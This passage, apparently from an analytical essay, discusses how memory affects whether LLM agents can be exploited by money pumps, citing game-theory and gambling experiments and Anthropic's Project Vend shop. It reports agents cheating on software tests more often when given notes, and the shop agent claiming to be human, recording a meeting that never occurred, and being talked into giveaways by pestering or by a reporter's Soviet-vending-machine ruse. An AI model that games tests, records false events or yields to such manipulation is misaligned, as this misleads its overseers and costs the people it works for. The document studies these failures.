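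Something similar could happen in a chain of trades. A manager approves the first $1 swap and tells the model not to bother her with such small amounts. The model saves a note that swaps need no approval, and the next two go through without review. A model without memory would have asked her each time, and she might have noticed that the trades were going in a circle.

However, Liang and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which the right action didn't depend on memory, so memory could only do harm. In a trade cycle, the record contains exactly the facts the model needs. The experiment is good evidence that memory can do harm, but it can't show whether the harm outweighs the benefit in a money pump. The harm also varies a lot between models. In another experiment, agents wrote notes while correcting outdated software tests and then faced tests they could pass only by cheating. The notes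 raised Claude Opus 4.8's rate of cheating from 29% to 74% but barely affected Claude Fable 5.

Models may also simply continue whatever pattern they find in a record. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had instances of the same model play repeated games with each other for up to 500 rounds. They tested seven open-weight models on four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Every prompt listed all players' decisions in the most recent rounds, and they varied the length of this list from 0 to 80 rounds.

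A short history helped the players cooperate. With no history, they hardly cooperated at all in two of the games. But in 18 of the 28 pairings of model and game, cooperation declined as the history grew longer. GPT-OSS 20B cooperated in 92.1% of Prisoner's Dilemma decisions with two rounds of history and in 20.6% with 80. Replacing the real history with an invented, cooperative one of the same length restored much of the cooperation, so the longer prompt can't have been the only cause of the decline.

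Liu and colleagues suggest that one hostile move stays in the record for many rounds and provokes others, which then fill the record. A record of accepted swaps could likewise keep a pump going. But a long record might also make a model more cautious, which would hurt with a partner who wants to cooperate but help against a trader running a pump. The decline in cooperation therefore isn't evidence that memory makes a model easier to exploit. The models, which included Mistral 7B and Llama 3.3 70B, were also fairly weak by current standards.

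The experiment closest to the three conditions of a money-pump test comes from *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026). Models chose between a sure amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. In the single condition, each choice had its own prompt. In the memory condition, each prompt also included the earlier questions and the model's answers. In the joint condition, one prompt listed all the gambles. Only two models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano, were tested in all three conditions, with 30 runs each.

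The table shows how often they took the gamble.

| Model | Average value of the gamble, compared with the sure amount | Single | Memory | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Higher | 94.3% | 73.9% | 81.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Lower | 10.0% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Equal | 38.1% | 46.7% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | Higher | 99.9% | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | Lower | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | Equal | 14.0% | 20.4% | 44.0% |

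Memory made Kimi K2.5 much worse at telling favourable gambles from unfavourable ones. The gap between how often it took each kind fell from 84 percentage points to 48, compared with 80 when it saw all the gambles together. GPT-5 nano's choices hardly changed when one option was better on average. When the options were equal, it took the gamble three times as often when it saw the gambles together as when it saw them one at a time, but a trader could extract only small fees from such ties.

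Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how good or bad each outcome would feel. In the curves they fitted to Kimi K2.5's answers, doubling a prize raised its rating by about 15% in the single condition, 47% with memory and 95% in the joint condition. Memory put the model's ratings roughly halfway between the other two conditions, but its choices followed average value less closely with memory than in either of them. A tester therefore can't estimate the effect of memory on a money pump by taking the midpoint between results from fresh contexts and results from a visible cycle.

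It isn't clear what in the record affected Kimi K2.5. The record contained the model's feeling ratings as well as its choices, and also made the prompts longer. In a second study, about buying stocks, the record contained only ratings and the effect was smaller. Kimi K2.5 took 99.9% of favourable gambles without memory and 91.7% with it.

A record also makes some new mistakes possible. The AI traders that Ouyang and Sui studied tended to sell shares that had gained value and keep those that had lost value, as human investors often do. What a trader paid for a share is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect whether to sell it. A model can make this mistake only if it has a record of what it paid. With a ledger, it could turn down a better laptop to avoid selling the old one at a loss.

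### A shopkeeper with notes

In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Customers immediately tried to make it misbehave. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack. It had a tool for keeping notes because the shop's full history would not have fitted in its context.

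The notes did not prevent repeated losses. Claudius sold metal cubes below cost, handed out discount codes to people who pestered it, and gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It may not have noted the plan, or it may have read the note and given in anyway.

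The notes weren't always true, either. While Claudius was claiming to be human, it recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. In a later conversation that relied on this record, Claudius would have had no way to tell that it was false.

Anthropic's follow-up *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a more successful second phase of the business. Claudius now ran on newer models and had a customer database and an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. Its instructions also told it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare. Anthropic considers the fixed procedures one of the most effective changes and compares them to "institutional memory". This fits the idea that a ledger needs a rule. But it's impossible to say how much the records themselves contributed, because Anthropic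 made many changes at once and customers were also getting tired of asking for deals.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic points out that the two agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. A firm that asks a second instance of the same model to approve every swap may have the same problem.

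Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to break the agent, Claudius. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), they talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all of its inventory. It lost more than $1,000 over three weeks, according to a participant's account in Hebrew, Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*. One reporter exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced that everything was free. This kind of persuasion depends on memory, because each message builds on the ones before it.

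Some of the losses came from a factual mistake, not from circular preferences, though they look a little like a money pump. If the shop buys a cube for $100 and sells it for $80, it ends up with no cube and $20 less. Claudius had instructions to make a profit, but it quoted prices for the cubes without doing any research. Anyone who compared the price with the invoice could have seen that the sale would lose money.

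The other losses resemble a money pump even less. Many were gifts, and some customers got what they wanted by making false claims, so they knew more than Claudius did, which Gustafsson's definition rules out. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful. If so, Claudius was more like the imaginary agent that accepts everything than like an agent with cyclic preferences.

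### Whether memory reveals one agent or makes one

If the forgetful man starts keeping a diary, he can find out what he did on Monday, but he was already one man rather than three before he had it. According to the policy argument, a ledger does the same for a language model. The policy already determined how the model would answer any prompt, including one that contains a ledger, so the firm doesn't create a new agent by sending the model a ledger.

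The three clerks, by contrast, are still three people if they start a logbook, although they can now coordinate. On the separate-agents view, three instances with a ledger are likewise three agents that can coordinate. Chalmers's account could count them as one agent or three, because enough memory might join several conversations into one memory thread, but it's unclear whether a three-line ledger is enough. On the view that Beckmann and Butlin prefer, there would presumably still be three agents, because a ledger carries none of the model's intermediate results into the next conversation.

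Ouyang and Sui ran markets in which 20 instances of the same model traded shares with each other. Each instance started with the same portfolio but had its own notes and trading record. If having the same weights were enough to make them one agent, that agent would have been trading with itself, so it seems more natural to call them 20 traders.

But a shared record isn't enough to make separate instances one agent either. The players in Liu and colleagues' games had the same weights and history, yet they still worked against each other because each had its own score. The instances that buy laptops for a firm also share a goal, so the case for treating them as one agent is stronger.

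How a model behaves when given a record of its past trades can't settle whether its separate conversations count as one agent. Suppose a shop gives up a laptop on Monday, and a different clerk reads the logbook on Wednesday and refuses to buy it back. She may refuse only because she doesn't want to waste the shop's money, which doesn't make her the same person as Monday's clerk. A forgetful man who reads about his earlier trades in his diary is the same person who made them, yet he might still pay the last dollar to trade B for A because he prefers A.

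Memory does change what we can reasonably expect of the third instance. With a ledger, the instance knows about the first two swaps, so ignorance of them, the best excuse under the separate-agents view, no longer applies. The instance can also follow a plan such as "refuse the third swap in any series", which no instance could carry out before. The ledger adds this ability even if the cyclic preferences were there from the start. If the firm deletes the ledger on Thursday, the weights, instructions and preferences will stay the same, but no instance will be able to keep to that plan.
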